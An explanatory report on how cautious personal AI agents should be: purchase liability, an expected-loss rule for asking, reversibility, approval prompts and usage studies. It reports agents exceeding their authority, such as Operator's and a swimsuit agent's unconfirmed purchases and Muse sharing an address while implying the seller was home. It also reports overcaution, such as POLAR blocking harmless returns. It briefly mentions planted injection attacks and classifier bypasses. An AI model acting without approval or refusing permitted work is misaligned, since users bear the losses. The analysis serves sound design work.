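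Card networks are also changing their rules. According to TinyFish, Visa's April 2026 rules require an agent's purchases to follow criteria the cardholder set. They also require businesses to include the cancellation policy in order confirmations and to keep those confirmations for at least 120 days. That roughly matches the usual period for a chargeback. But the chargeback period for something like a concert ticket can start on the date of the event, so a business that counts the 120 days from the purchase could delete the confirmation before the dispute begins.

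These records are most useful when the charge doesn't match what the user approved. If the user approved $30 and the shop charged $300, the record should settle the dispute. If the agent bought something without asking, the lack of a recorded approval is also good evidence.

A record of approval can also count against the user. Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Can’t Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy*, describes how the investor Matt Smith's agent put 72 eggs in his supermarket cart, though eggs weren't on his list. Smith checked out the cart himself. A record of that checkout would prove that he approved the eggs, and only a record of the original list would show the agent's mistake.

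Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) considers a case in which a user tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it, and the agent orders it anyway. The shop has a record of the order from the user's account, the agent's company has the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has the charge. All three records may be accurate, but none connects the charge to the instruction. The shop may have accepted an access token that the user approved weeks earlier for purchases in general.

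The article proposes that the agent's company turn each request into limits that other systems can check, such as "search for 15 minutes, no purchase", and sign them. The user would approve these limits before the agent starts, and the shop would check them before accepting an order. This would have stopped the shirt order instead of just documenting it. It would have stopped the egg purchase only if the limits listed every item.

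Approvals will probably become less specific. Constantin reports that OpenAI expects users to eventually hand over purchases entirely, within limits on spending, categories or time periods. If Smith had authorised his agent to spend up to $200 a month on groceries, 72 eggs would have been within the limit, and the record would have helped him even less.

### What is still unsettled

By late 2026, no regulator in the US, the EU or the UK had settled who pays when an authorised agent makes an honest mistake. Fortune's *AI shopping agents are coming. No one is ready for them* (2026) quotes an expert who calls liability "wide open" and subject to negotiation between companies. In Loyd's *CBA Releases White Paper Examining Agentic AI, Consumer Payments, and the Future*, the Consumer Bankers Association identifies a potential gap in how the two laws behind Regulations E and Z apply to agents' payments,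 but doesn't call for immediate new regulation. Its members would be among those paying if regulators made banks cover the loss.

GLEIF's *Agentic AI in Payments* (2026) argues that existing law can allocate liability, and that what is missing is reliable proof that a user delegated authority to an agent. GLEIF runs a global system for identifying organisations, so it has an interest in this conclusion. Courts may well be able to decide these cases without new laws. But the existing American rules would probably leave users with most of the losses, and better proof of delegation would make that outcome more certain.

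The UK is further along in considering this question. In comments reported by Pinsent Masons, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said that how to settle disputes and who is liable for erroneous transactions are among the biggest issues. The Treasury's July consultation on payments law also covers agents. Freshfields suggests that regulators might copy the scheme that reimburses customers who have been tricked. That would suit cases where a criminal deceives an agent, but if an agent orders the wrong boots by mistake, there is no criminal's bank to share the cost.

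US Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act in July. Under the bill, agents that act for users with limited, revocable authority would generally have to keep real-time records, and the national standards institute would have to find or develop ways to verify what a user had delegated. According to Fortune's article on the shirt, the bill wouldn't expressly require a chain of evidence linking the user's instruction to the shop's and payment service's records. Even with that evidence, the user would get no money back unless somebody had a duty to pay.

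A card company or an agent's developer could accept that duty voluntarily, and it might not cost much. Suppose an agent gets 2% of purchases wrong, users recover the full price in nine out of ten of those cases, and the average loss in the rest is $80. Covering those losses would cost

0.02 × 0.1 × $80 = $0.16

per purchase. The company would need some way to tell an agent's mistake from a change of mind, and a record of the original instruction would be very useful for that.

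### A swimsuit nobody ordered

In October, InternetUA reported that a user had asked an agent only to suggest a replacement for a swimsuit she had returned. The agent ordered one with money from the earlier refund, skipping the usual confirmation step. This was an unrequested purchase, one of the four kinds of mistake. The brief article doesn't identify the country or the shop, or mention whether she got her money back.

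Her quickest remedy would have been to ask the shop to cancel the order before it sent the parcel. Once the parcel was sent, she could have returned the swimsuit under the shop's policy or, in the EU or the UK, used her right of withdrawal, as long as she left any hygiene seal in place. If she had paid by card and the shop had taken the swimsuit back without refunding her, she could have disputed the payment because of the missing refund.

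Disputing the payment as unauthorised would have been harder. The missing confirmation is good evidence that she didn't approve the order, but an American bank could reply that she had given the agent access to her account. Wearing the swimsuit would have ruined this claim, because she would have benefited from the purchase.

The source of the money matters too. If the shop had kept the earlier refund as store credit, there would have been no card payment to charge back. Regulation E probably wouldn't have applied either, because its definition of a prepaid account generally requires that the money can be spent at several unrelated shops. She would have had to rely on the shop for a refund, which might have been store credit again.

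ChatGPT Wallet launched five weeks later. Its device check is designed to prevent this kind of order, but it might not have stopped this one, because an agent can spend store credit without a card token. The shop or the agent would have needed its own confirmation step.

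## Setting caution for each kind of task

How often an agent should ask before acting depends on how likely it is to be wrong, how much harm a mistake would do even after an attempt to undo it, and how much trouble asking causes the user. An agent that asked before every action would save its user very little time, but if it never asked, it would eventually make a mistake such as emailing the wrong client.

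### Act, ask or do nothing

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Eric Horvitz proposed a general rule that an assistant should take the action with the highest expected utility for the user. He applied it to LookOut, a program that read each email as the user opened it, estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something, and then filled in an appointment, asked first, or did nothing.

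Each choice has one value if the user wants the appointment and another if not. Suppose the values are:

| | User wants it | User doesn't want it |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1.0 | 0 |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 0.8 |

If the probability that the user wants the appointment is *g*, acting is worth 1.0*g* + 0(1 − *g*) on average, and the averages for the other two rows are calculated the same way. With these made-up values, LookOut should do nothing when *g* is below 29%, ask when it is between 29% and 86%, and act when it is above 86%.

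Making an action easier to undo lowers the threshold for how sure the assistant must be that the user wants it. If the user can dismiss an unwanted appointment with one click, and this raises the value of that outcome from 0 to 0.5, LookOut should act whenever *g* is above 50%. Horvitz notes that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, which can raise the threshold.

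### Adding the undo window

A personal agent is usually acting on a request, so the main risk is that it carries out the request wrongly. The extension of Horvitz's rule below accounts for mistakes the user can undo. It is an untested illustration, and all the numbers are invented.

- *p* is the chance that the agent's proposed action is wrong.
- *m* is the share of wrong actions that the user misses when asked.
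- *d* is the chance of catching a mistake within the undo window.
- *k* is the cost of undoing it, including any residue.
- *h* is the loss if the mistake stands.
- *a* is the cost of asking.

An action that turns out to be wrong costs *dk* + (1 − *d*)*h* on average. If the agent never asks, it therefore loses *p* times that amount per action. If it asks, the user pays *a* every time but still suffers the share *m* of mistakes that get through. Asking is worthwhile when the loss it prevents is greater than its cost:

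*p*(1 − *m*)[*dk* + (1 − *d*)*h*] > *a*

Suppose the agent is wrong 3% of the time, the user misses 30% of its mistakes when asked, and each question costs $0.25 (30 seconds of the user's time at $30 an hour).

| Action | *d* | *k* | *h* | Loss prevented by asking | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a private calendar entry | 0.9 | $0.50 | $20 | $0.05 | Act |
| Move a file to the bin | 0.95 | $1 | $100 | $0.12 | Act |
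| Buy something returnable | 0.8 | $8 | $60 | $0.39 | Ask |
| Delete a file permanently | 0 | – | $100 | $2.10 | Ask |
| Email a client | 0.2 | $0 | $200 | $3.36 | Ask |

The two file operations have the same *h*, so the difference between $0.12 and $2.10 comes entirely from the bin. With these values of *p*, *m* and *a*, the agent should ask whenever a mistake would cost more than $11.90 on average, after allowing for the chance of undoing it.

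As an agent becomes more accurate, it can stop asking about some tasks much sooner than others. It could stop asking about the returnable purchase once its error rate fell below 1.9%, but for the client email, the rate would have to fall below 0.22%.

If users miss 90% of mistakes instead of 30%, the value of asking about the purchase drops to $0.06, and under the rule the agent should act without asking. The purchase is still as risky as before, but asking is now nearly useless, so the agent needs some other safeguard.

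The rule also assumes that approving an action doesn't change how carefully users check it afterwards. Someone who has approved an order may pay less attention to the confirmation email, which would lower *d*. Because the rule minimises the average loss, a user who couldn't afford to lose $2,000 should want more questions than it recommends.

### Batches and late discoveries

An agent can ask one question about several actions, so the expected savings add up while the user answers only once. Asking before moving a single file to the bin isn't worth the $0.25 cost, but asking about three together is. For private calendar entries, asking becomes worthwhile when there are five.

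That calculation assumes the user checks a list as carefully as a single item. A list of 600 file names takes longer to read, which raises *a*, and one wrong name is easy to miss, which raises *m*. Showing the user a small first batch keeps both low.

The longer a user takes to notice a mistake, the lower *d* is and the more valuable it is to ask first. For a file that somebody opens only once a year, in a bin that keeps it for 30 days, *d* falls from 95% to about 8%, and the value of asking rises from $0.12 to $1.93. So the agent can bin last week's duplicate photo without asking, but it should ask about last year's tax records. A user may not notice that a calendar entry has the wrong time zone until the day of the event. If *d* is zero for that entry, the value of asking is $0.42, which is still enough to justify a question.

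In a long task, the agent also has to decide when to ask. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) extends Horvitz's approach to tasks where one mistake spoils every later step. Its model places checkpoints to minimize the time the user spends confirming results plus the expected time spent finding a mistake, correcting it and waiting for the agent to redo the work. In one five-step example, the agent gets each of the first two steps right 70% of the time and the others 85% or 90% of the time. Once the user has confirmed the first step, the best plan is to check after the second and third steps, then run the last two without a check between them.

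In an experiment with 48 people, tasks took 13.54% less time with these checkpoints than with a single check at the end, and 39 of the participants preferred them. The agent was a simulation with planted errors, and the tasks were shopping, image editing and a cooking game. Everything that went wrong could be redone, so the model counts only time. It would need an extra penalty for steps that can't be redone, such as sending an email.

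*h* also has to include whatever follows from a mistake. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that an early irreversible step limits which corrections are possible later. For example, if a user asks an agent to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next one, the cancellation seems to have a low *h* if the agent considers it alone. But if the next flight is full, the user is left without a flight.

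In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) saw agents make this mistake, cancelling first and only then finding that no suitable seat was available. They tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. The two versions in each pair differed by a single change, such as a missing detail or a failed tool, so that the agent should complete one and stop or ask in the other. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both versions correctly in 59.5% of pairs, and 13 of the 17 models scored below 50%. Newer models may well do better, but in these tests skill at completing tasks was largely independent of skill at knowing when to stop. Using an agent's own confidence in place of *p* is therefore risky.

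### What a question costs

A flat $0.25 per question is a simplification, because some questions are much more annoying than others. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) scores the attention each question takes. Every question gets one point, plus up to one more if it is hard to read and up to another if the answer wasn't needed or the agent could have found it elsewhere. When human judges compared two conversations with the same number of questions, they agreed with this measure 75% of the time about which took more effort.

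The researchers then limited eight models to one, two or three questions per task in simulated customer service. This reduced the demand on users' attention by 36–73%, and the models still earned 86–94% of the reward they had earned with unlimited questions, so many of those questions were evidently not worth asking.

These results suggest that an agent should look up the user's shoe size in an old order before asking for it, and interrupt only for decisions that the user alone can make. They don't justify skipping approval for a payment, because the limit didn't apply to confirmations that the service required.

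### Between acting and asking

The rule so far offers only two choices, but several others fall between them or beyond them:

- **Draft only:** the agent prepares an email or fills a shopping cart, and the user takes the last step.
- **Act and notify:** the agent acts, then tells the user what it did and how long there is to undo it.
- **Hold, then act:** the agent announces the action and goes ahead after a delay unless the user stops it.
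- **Act within a budget:** the user approves a limit once, such as $200 a month for groceries.
- **Ask:** the agent does nothing until the user answers.
- **Leave to the user:** the agent gives information, and the user does the task.

Drafting follows one of Horvitz's principles, that an uncertain assistant should do less but do it correctly. When LookOut couldn't work out a meeting's exact time, it showed the user the relevant week instead of guessing.

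Notifying can be better than asking when a mistake is cheap to undo. For the returnable purchase, acting silently loses $0.55 on average, while asking loses $0.42, including $0.25 for the question. If a notification with the return deadline raises *d* from 0.8 to 0.95 and takes $0.05 of the user's attention, the average loss is $0.37, including that attention. The agent should therefore buy the item and notify the user.

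Users miss important notifications when there are too many. Bansal and colleagues imagine an agent that manages a user's social media accounts and reports every draft and schedule change. The user receives dozens of updates and misses one about a post that the agent has moved to coincide with a sensitive industry event. An agent should report purchases individually but could put forty relabelled emails in a weekly summary.

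If the user doesn't respond, the agent goes ahead after a hold but not after a question. Going ahead is convenient for a routine reply but dangerous for the client email. Sending that email without notifying the user first loses $4.80 on average. Asking first reduces the loss to $1.69, including the cost of the question. An hour's hold reduces it only to $3.12, assuming the user sees the notice in time in half of cases.

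A budget, unlike all of these, limits the total loss without helping the user spot a particular mistake. An agent with $200 for groceries can still buy 72 unwanted eggs, but not a plane ticket to Japan.

Some mistakes are so expensive that the risk is too high even if the agent asks the user first. Suppose an agent prepares a $20,000 transfer to a new recipient, and nobody could recover the money. With the same error rates as before, asking still leaves an average loss of $180. If the user would take ten minutes to make the transfer and get it wrong once in 500 times, doing it personally would cost an average of about $45, including the time. The user should make the transfer, though the agent can still find the invoice.

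### Matching tasks to caution

The table below applies these choices to common tasks, assuming ordinary amounts of money and an agent that is usually right. The recovery column summarises how reversible each task is.

| Task | Recovery from a mistake | Usual choice | When to be stricter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read or search | Nothing to undo | Act | The agent might pass the contents on |
| Add a private calendar entry | Restorable | Act | It involves another time zone |
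| Edit a document | Restorable from a confirmed copy | Act and notify | No copy exists, or others are editing |
| Move a file to the bin | Restorable, often for 30 days | Act and notify | There are several files, or the user rarely opens them |
| Delete a file permanently | Irreversible without a backup | Ask | The file is the only copy of something valuable |
| Create a mail filter | Restorable while the mail still exists | Act and notify, only labelling mail at first | It deletes or forwards mail |
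| Send a routine reply | Irreversible, usually minor | Hold, then act | It agrees to something |
| Email a client or stranger | Irreversible | Draft only, or ask | It has an attachment |
| Share private information | Irreversible | Ask, naming the recipient | The user can't change it, as with a diagnosis |
| Invite guests | Hard to recover once they make plans | Ask | They have to travel |
| Book with free cancellation | Compensable until the deadline | Act and notify | The deadline is only hours away |
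| Cancel a booking | Hard to recover if somebody takes the place | Ask | There is no replacement yet |
| Buy a flight | Compensable, often for 24 hours | Ask | The airline bans agents |
| Buy something returnable | Compensable | Act within a budget and notify | The item is expensive |
| Buy an engraved or final-sale item | Usually irreversible | Ask | The agent chose the engraving |
| Start a subscription or trial | Compensable at first, but past payments are usually lost | Ask | Nothing will alert the user to the charge |
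| Send an instant payment | Hard to recover | Ask | The recipient is new or the amount is large |

An agent can often switch to a safer action instead of asking. If it moves a file to the bin instead of deleting it permanently, the expected loss from a mistake falls from $3.00 to $0.18. This reduces the loss more than asking would, and it doesn't interrupt anyone.

The strictness of a setting should also depend on the user. LookOut let people enter their own values or set the two thresholds directly. Few users of a personal agent would want to estimate *h* for seventeen tasks, but many could say that they want to see every email to a client.

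### POLAR's test of refusing risky actions

POLAR, the system by Kang and colleagues, tests a much stricter policy. It looks for a series of steps that would reverse each proposed change, and refuses the change if there is no good way to undo it.

Each reversing step gets a score from 0 to 1. An exact reversal typically scores 1, and one that works only under a certain condition scores 0.99 while that condition holds. Steps that only compensate for an action score less, depending on what the user loses. An action that affects outsiders or uses something up scores 0.

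A series of steps gets the score of its weakest step, so one with steps of 1, 0.99 and 0.855 scores 0.855. That is above POLAR's threshold of 0.80, so the agent may proceed. If one step scored 0, POLAR would block the action whatever the other steps scored. This makes sense for plans that need every step to work, since a refundable hotel doesn't help someone recover the cost of a non-refundable flight.

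Kang and colleagues tested POLAR in October 2026 on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. The table shows the change in average task reward (on a scale from 0 to 1) compared with the same model without POLAR, rounded to two decimal places.

| Model | Retail | Airline | Telecoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.03 | +0.18 | +0.05 |
| Gemini Flash-Lite | −0.03 | +0.11 | 0.00 |
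| Nemotron-9B | −0.03 | +0.11 | −0.05 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.10 | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.21 | −0.12 | −0.06 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −0.24 | −0.07 | +0.02 |

The eight improvements include four of the six airline results but only one of the retail results. The two models that did best at airline and retail tasks without POLAR got worse at both with it, and their retail scores fell more than any other model's.

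Even the airline gains may have little to do with finding ways to undo changes. A weak agent may simply do better when something stops it from changing bookings. In a separate test with Qwen3-8B, Kang and colleagues removed every kind of reversal except exact ones. The airline list contained no exact reversals, so this version blocked nearly every change. Reward rose by 0.087 with this version and by 0.080 with the full system.

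Task reward measures whether the agent finished the job correctly, not whether POLAR prevented harm. If a customer wants to return a pair of shoes and POLAR blocks the return, the reward falls even though the return was harmless. If POLAR stops an agent from cancelling the wrong flight but the agent still can't finish the task, the reward is the same as if the agent had cancelled it. The reward also doesn't distinguish a $2 mistake from a $2,000 one. POLAR blocked 1,745 decisions, but nobody labelled which would have been harmful or which the customer had authorised.

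The rule for asking would predict the retail losses. POLAR considers only whether an action can be reversed, so it treats a return the customer has just requested the same as one the agent has invented. When the customer has requested the return, *p* is low and a question would settle any doubt. POLAR has a setting that asks for consent instead of refusing, but Kang and colleagues withheld its results because their records conflicted. Comparing that setting with outright refusal would help designers of personal agents more than another test of refusal alone.

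### Is reversibility a good guide to caution?

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that agents always get approval for irreversible actions and generally proceed without it for reversible ones. It treats deletions, emails and purchases all as irreversible. It also advises considering cost, confidence and the effect on other people, but the rule based on reversibility alone is easy to remember and probably more common in practice.

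One objection to setting caution by reversibility is that many harmless actions are irreversible, while some costly ones are refundable. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) notes that an agent that checks only whether it can restore the original state treats breaking one vase like breaking a hundred. An agent that must never do anything irreversible also can't make an omelette, because it would have to break the eggs.

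The objection is right about reversibility used alone. The formula handles these cases because it includes the size of the loss:

| Action | Can the user undo it? | *d* | *k* | *h* | Loss prevented by asking | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send a birthday greeting | No | 0 | – | $2 | $0.04 | Act |
| Give a stranger a home address | No | 0 | – | $5,000 | $105.00 | Ask |
| Order a $2,000 sofa with free returns | Yes | 0.95 | $10 | $2,000 | $2.30 | Ask |

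An agent's caution should depend on both how reversible a task is and how severe a mistake would be. If it considered only reversibility, it would ask before sending a greeting but order a sofa without asking, when it should do the opposite. Using severity alone would also be a mistake, because the agent would treat moving a $100 file to the bin like deleting it permanently.

Reversibility is most useful when nobody can estimate the loss. Suppose a message to a new acquaintance is almost certainly harmless, with a loss of $2 if it is wrong, but has a 1% chance of doing $5,000 of damage. The average loss is about $52, and asking is worth $1.09. If the user could withdraw the message after learning which case it was, the agent could send it and find out. Because no one can withdraw it, the agent has to account for the small chance of serious harm before sending it.

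Classifying actions by reversibility may also save fewer questions than hoped. Waghmare and Sufi applied their Reversibility Classes to recordings of an older agent doing 1,209 tasks that involved no attack. Their system, which also becomes stricter about outgoing messages once the agent has read data, would have asked the user 1,904 questions, compared with 1,895 for a crude rule of asking before every change. Either way, that is about 1.6 questions per task, or $0.39 per task if each question costs $0.25. The recordings can't show whether the questions would have been good ones. But to interrupt its user much less often, an agent needs information about severity, or alternatives to asking, such as notifying.

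### Training agents to keep a way back

A rule outside the agent can stop a bad action. Researchers have also tried to train agents to prefer situations they can get out of. The early work used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward.

In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots using a program in which one part learned a task and another learned to return to the starting position. Before each move, the second part estimated how well it could return afterwards. If the estimate fell below a set threshold, it took over and returned the robot to the start. In a simple grid world, a stricter threshold reduced the number of times a person would have had to intervene by 78% without slowing learning. On a harder task, in which a simulated runner could fall off a cliff, the method needed about a tenth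 as many interventions as ordinary training.

Krakovna and colleagues wanted agents to avoid needless damage while still breaking eggs for an omelette. They subtract a penalty from the task reward, so a large enough reward can justify an irreversible step. The penalty depends on how many situations the agent has made harder to reach:

penalty = average over all states *s* of max(*R*₀(*s*) − *R*(*s*), 0)

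Here *R*(*s*) measures how easily the agent can reach state *s* after its action, and *R*₀(*s*) measures how easily it could have reached *s* if it had done nothing at that step. Breaking a hundred vases makes more states unreachable than breaking one, so it gets a larger penalty.

Comparing the result of an agent's actions with what would have happened if it had done nothing, instead of with the starting state, removes an incentive to block changes that would have happened anyway. In one test world, a plate of sushi moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry person. An agent that tries to preserve the starting state takes the sushi off the belt, because eating it is irreversible. A personal agent with the same preference might interfere when its user deliberately throws something away.

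*Learning to Undo* (2025) combined an estimate of reversibility with the ability to roll back. In two small test environments, this reduced catastrophic failures and illegal actions by more than 99%. Rollback was essential, and one of the estimators made results worse when the agent used it without rollback. Predicting whether an action can be undone may therefore do harm in a system that provides no way to undo it.

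All of these agents could practise in worlds where mistakes cost nothing. A personal agent can't learn about email by sending thousands of bad messages, so recent work uses simulated tools. Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Doubt*, trained a controller that chooses between asking the user, searching, acting reversibly and committing to something irreversible. It scores each option much as Horvitz did:

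score = predicted success − *λ* × interaction cost − *η* × risk of a critical error

A critical error is an irreversible action taken without the required authorisation, and *λ* and *η* set the weights of the two penalties. To get training data, the researchers paused simulated tasks at 1,036 points and tried each available option in a separate copy of the situation. The controller raised a small model's overall benchmark score by up to 0.0575. It worked better when it handed control back after choosing the same kind of action three times in a row than when it supervised constantly.

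Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, trained small models on simulated office tasks to ask before deleting events or sending email. Before training, their main model took 94 such actions without confirmation in 498 office tasks. After training on similar tasks, it took none. The training carried over only partly to an online shop with unfamiliar tools, because the model had learned to rely on the names of the tools it practised with. Adding each tool's effect to its description helped only a little. A model that reliably asks before deleting a calendar event may still place an order without asking, so a shopping agent needs a separate check before it pays.

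## What is known about approval prompts

An approval prompt prevents a mistake only if it appears before the mistaken action and the user then notices the error. Companies publish their rules for when prompts appear. There is much less evidence about what users notice, and most of it comes from programmers working with coding agents.

### What current products ask about

Users can set ChatGPT to ask for approval every time it acts in a connected app, only before making changes, only before higher-risk actions or, for some apps, never. When asked, they can refuse, allow that one action or allow future low-risk actions as well. Some prompts also offer "Always allow". OpenAI says an action may need extra review because it can affect another service, expose sensitive information or be difficult to undo. Reversibility is therefore a stated criterion, but OpenAI's list of examples is broad and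 includes both creating and deleting files.

OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes custom rules for what a dot may do on its own, and a separate check before it acts. When ChatGPT works with files on the user's own computer, its standard mode lets it edit anything in its current workspace without asking, but it asks before using the internet or going outside that workspace. This limits how far a mistake can spread, though an agent could still overwrite the only copy of a letter in the workspace.

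Muse needs a separate approval for each purchase, even if the user has already connected the shop and saved a card, according to GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026). Permission to read email doesn't cover sending it. Users can also check a log of Muse's actions, watch its browser, and take over or stop the task.

xAI's Grok Bot puts each proposed action through Auto Review, an automatic check that lets most actions run and shows the user a card for the rest. As xAI's *Approvals, security, and privacy* explains, some cards carry a warning such as "This can't be undone". Users can add up to 20 rules for actions that always need approval. Mistral's agent, called Work, has a simpler rule. Mistral AI's *Safety and approvals* says it asks before creating, modifying, sending, posting or deleting anything in a connected tool, unless the user has allowed that function in advance.

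| Product | Sending email | Buying | Role of reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's connected apps | May need approval, depending on the setting | The same | One of three stated criteria |
| Muse | Needs its own permission | Needs approval every time | None in GeekRadar's account |
| Grok Bot | Auto Review decides; email from background work waits as a draft | A saved card needs no separate approval | Some prompts warn that an action is permanent |
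| Mistral's Work | Needs approval unless allowed in advance | Not mentioned | None; the rule separates reading from changing |

The products differ most on purchases. Muse shows an approval prompt before buying a $5 phone cable, while Grok Bot can fill in a saved card at checkout without a separate approval. xAI advises users who want to approve every payment not to save a card.

Mistral's rule is easy to understand, but it requires a prompt for both a private calendar entry and an email to a client. Grok Bot's warning is more useful because it shows the user which prompts to check carefully. None of the permission guides from OpenAI, xAI and Mistral describes a prompt that includes the deadline or cost of undoing an action. For a flight, "free to cancel until 3 pm tomorrow" might help the user more than a general warning.

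Products also need a rule for unanswered prompts. When Grok Bot asks for approval of background work, the prompt expires after 30 minutes and the bot doesn't act. If the user started the task in a chat, the prompt waits until the user answers or sends another message. Both rules are safe for an email to a client, but a user could lose a cheap hotel room if a 30-minute prompt expires while they are asleep.

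### A dozen eggs and a keyboard

OpenAI launched Operator, an agent with its own web browser, in January 2025. Futurism quoted OpenAI's safety rule that Operator "should ask for approval" before any significant action, such as submitting an order or sending an email. The next month, Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at *The Washington Post*, asked it to look for cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for $31 without getting his confirmation.

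AARP's *Are You Ready to Let an AI Agent Shop for You?* describes the purchase as an early failure. Operator's successor, ChatGPT agent, kept the rule of asking for approval before purchases and emails, and OpenAI also trained it to refuse bank transfers. But a rule that the model has to follow can fail in the same way. The purchase check in ChatGPT Wallet, which Constantin describes, is more reliable because the agent can't supply the user's face or fingerprint.

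A user can also remove a prompt without realising it. When Muse gave out a seller's home address in September, early reports treated this as an action without permission, but Sood (2026) noted in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* that Meta was still investigating and that Muse might have acted on permission it already had.

EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026) supports that possibility. The seller, Matt Robb of Toronto, had a standing setting that let Muse answer Facebook Marketplace messages, but he expected to be asked again for approval before anyone visited. Muse arranged for a buyer to collect a keyboard while Robb was away, and its reply suggested he was at home. The buyer waited about 20 minutes and left without the keyboard.

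The setting let the agent send a buyer the seller's address without a prompt, just as it let the agent send "yes, it's still available." It must have looked reasonable because most replies to a buyer are harmless. "Always allow" buttons create the same risk, because the user sees one action and approves others that may be harder to undo. A standing permission for replies could still require a prompt for addresses, phone numbers and appointments.

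### How often people say yes

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve nearly all of its permission prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that they accepted 93%. In August 2026 the company put the figure at 97%, according to Pipeline Mag's *Claude Code Mods Can Approve Commands Before the Classifier Sees Them* (2026), an AI-generated article that quotes the announcement.

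A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If an agent proposes the wrong action 3% of the time, a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of its proposals. To judge the reviewers, we need to know what share of the wrong actions they refused.

Pipeline Mag reports that in a controlled study by Anthropic, human reviewers caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands, while an automatic classifier blocked 89%. If users of personal agents caught mistakes at the same low rate, a question would be justified under the formula for when to ask only when a mistake cost more than about $61 on average, instead of $11.90.

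That comparison may be too pessimistic because commands are hard to read, and a user is more likely to spot the wrong day in "Saturday, March 13" than a dangerous option in a line of code. Anthropic also used the study to justify making its classifier the default. But some everyday mistakes are just as hard to spot. GeekRadar points out that an order for the wrong shoe size looks plausible when the price is correct. There doesn't seem to be a published detection rate for errands such as bookings and orders.

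Digital Applied's *Should Your AI Agent Ask First or Act First?* (2026) cites a 2020 review which found that attention to a computer security warning declines after two or three exposures. It also cites a 2013 study of 25.4 million browser warnings by Akhawe and Felt, which found that Chrome users clicked through 70.2% of the warnings about a site's encrypted connection.

However, people ignore some warnings more than others. In the same study, Chrome users clicked through only about a quarter of malware and phishing warnings. Many of the connection warnings were false alarms caused by badly configured websites, so users often had good reason to continue. Similarly, if a personal agent asks about every calendar entry, its user will have clicked "Allow" many times before it proposes a bank transfer.

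### Anthropic's study of a million tool calls

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is the largest published study of how people supervise agents. It uses a sample of 998,481 tool calls by agents that other companies and developers had built on Claude, as well as data from Claude Code sessions, which Anthropic can follow from start to finish.

In the sample of tool calls:

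- 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as an email to a customer
- 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way
- 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as limited permissions or an approval step

The first figure amounts to about 8,000 calls. It is far below the 21.5% of tools that Waghmare and Sufi classed as irreversible, because their registry counts each tool once, however often agents call it. At a rate of 0.8%, an agent that needed approval only for irreversible actions would send one prompt for every 125 calls.

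The 73% is an upper limit, because Claude classified the calls and sometimes labeled them as having human involvement when they had none. Involvement also doesn't mean that anyone approved the call. The share of calls with human involvement fell from 87% for the simplest tasks to 67% for complex ones, probably in part because approving each step becomes impractical when there are many.

Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns (stretches of work between the agent starting and stopping), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving each action to monitoring the work and stepping in when necessary.

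This reading is plausible, but an interruption doesn't necessarily catch a mistake. In 32% of interruptions the user was adding technical context or correcting Claude, and in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks. The product asked for approval by default at the time, so some of the change may just reflect people finding the setting they had wanted from the start.

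The study provides little evidence about personal errands. Nearly half the calls involved software engineering, where people can test the result before releasing it. A programmer may also be watching the screen and able to interrupt, since half of Claude Code's turns last less than about 45 seconds. Someone whose agent answers email overnight can't do that. The sample covers only one company's models in late 2025 and early 2026, and it may include simulated actions. Because the study counts individual calls, it gives more weight to tasks with many steps.

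Anthropic argues against rules that would require people to approve every action, because it thinks they would add friction without necessarily making agents safer. Its data show that many people stop using approval prompts when they have a choice, but its study didn't compare the harm agents caused with and without prompts.

### Counting the questions

Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded tasks to test whether classifying actions could spare users questions about those that are easy to undo. The recordings were of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. They included 1,209 ordinary runs and a separate set in which someone had planted malicious instructions in material the agent read. In 29 runs from that set, Waghmare and Sufi could link a successful attack to a particular action.

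| Rule for asking | Questions in ordinary runs | Successful ordinary runs without a question (of 770) | Attack actions that would prompt a question (of 29) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe actions only | 1,087 | 312 | 9 |
| Every change | 1,895 | 118 | 18 |
| Reversibility Classes | 1,904 | 119 | 29 |

Classifying by reversibility did not reduce the number of questions overall, because the rule let only restorable changes through and the recordings contained very few of them. Of the 1,209 runs, 1,112 were customer service for an airline, a shop or a telecoms company. In every one of those runs, the reversibility rule led to exactly as many questions as the rule about changes. Cancelling a flight or altering an order is compensable at best, so both rules require the agent to ask first.

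The results differed only in two smaller groups. The reversibility rule led to 24 questions instead of 28 in office tasks, and 47 instead of 34 in tasks on the messaging service Slack. All 13 extra questions came from treating a web visit as a possible leak once the agent had read data, since a web address can carry information out. The same assumption accounts for all 11 additional attack actions in the last row.

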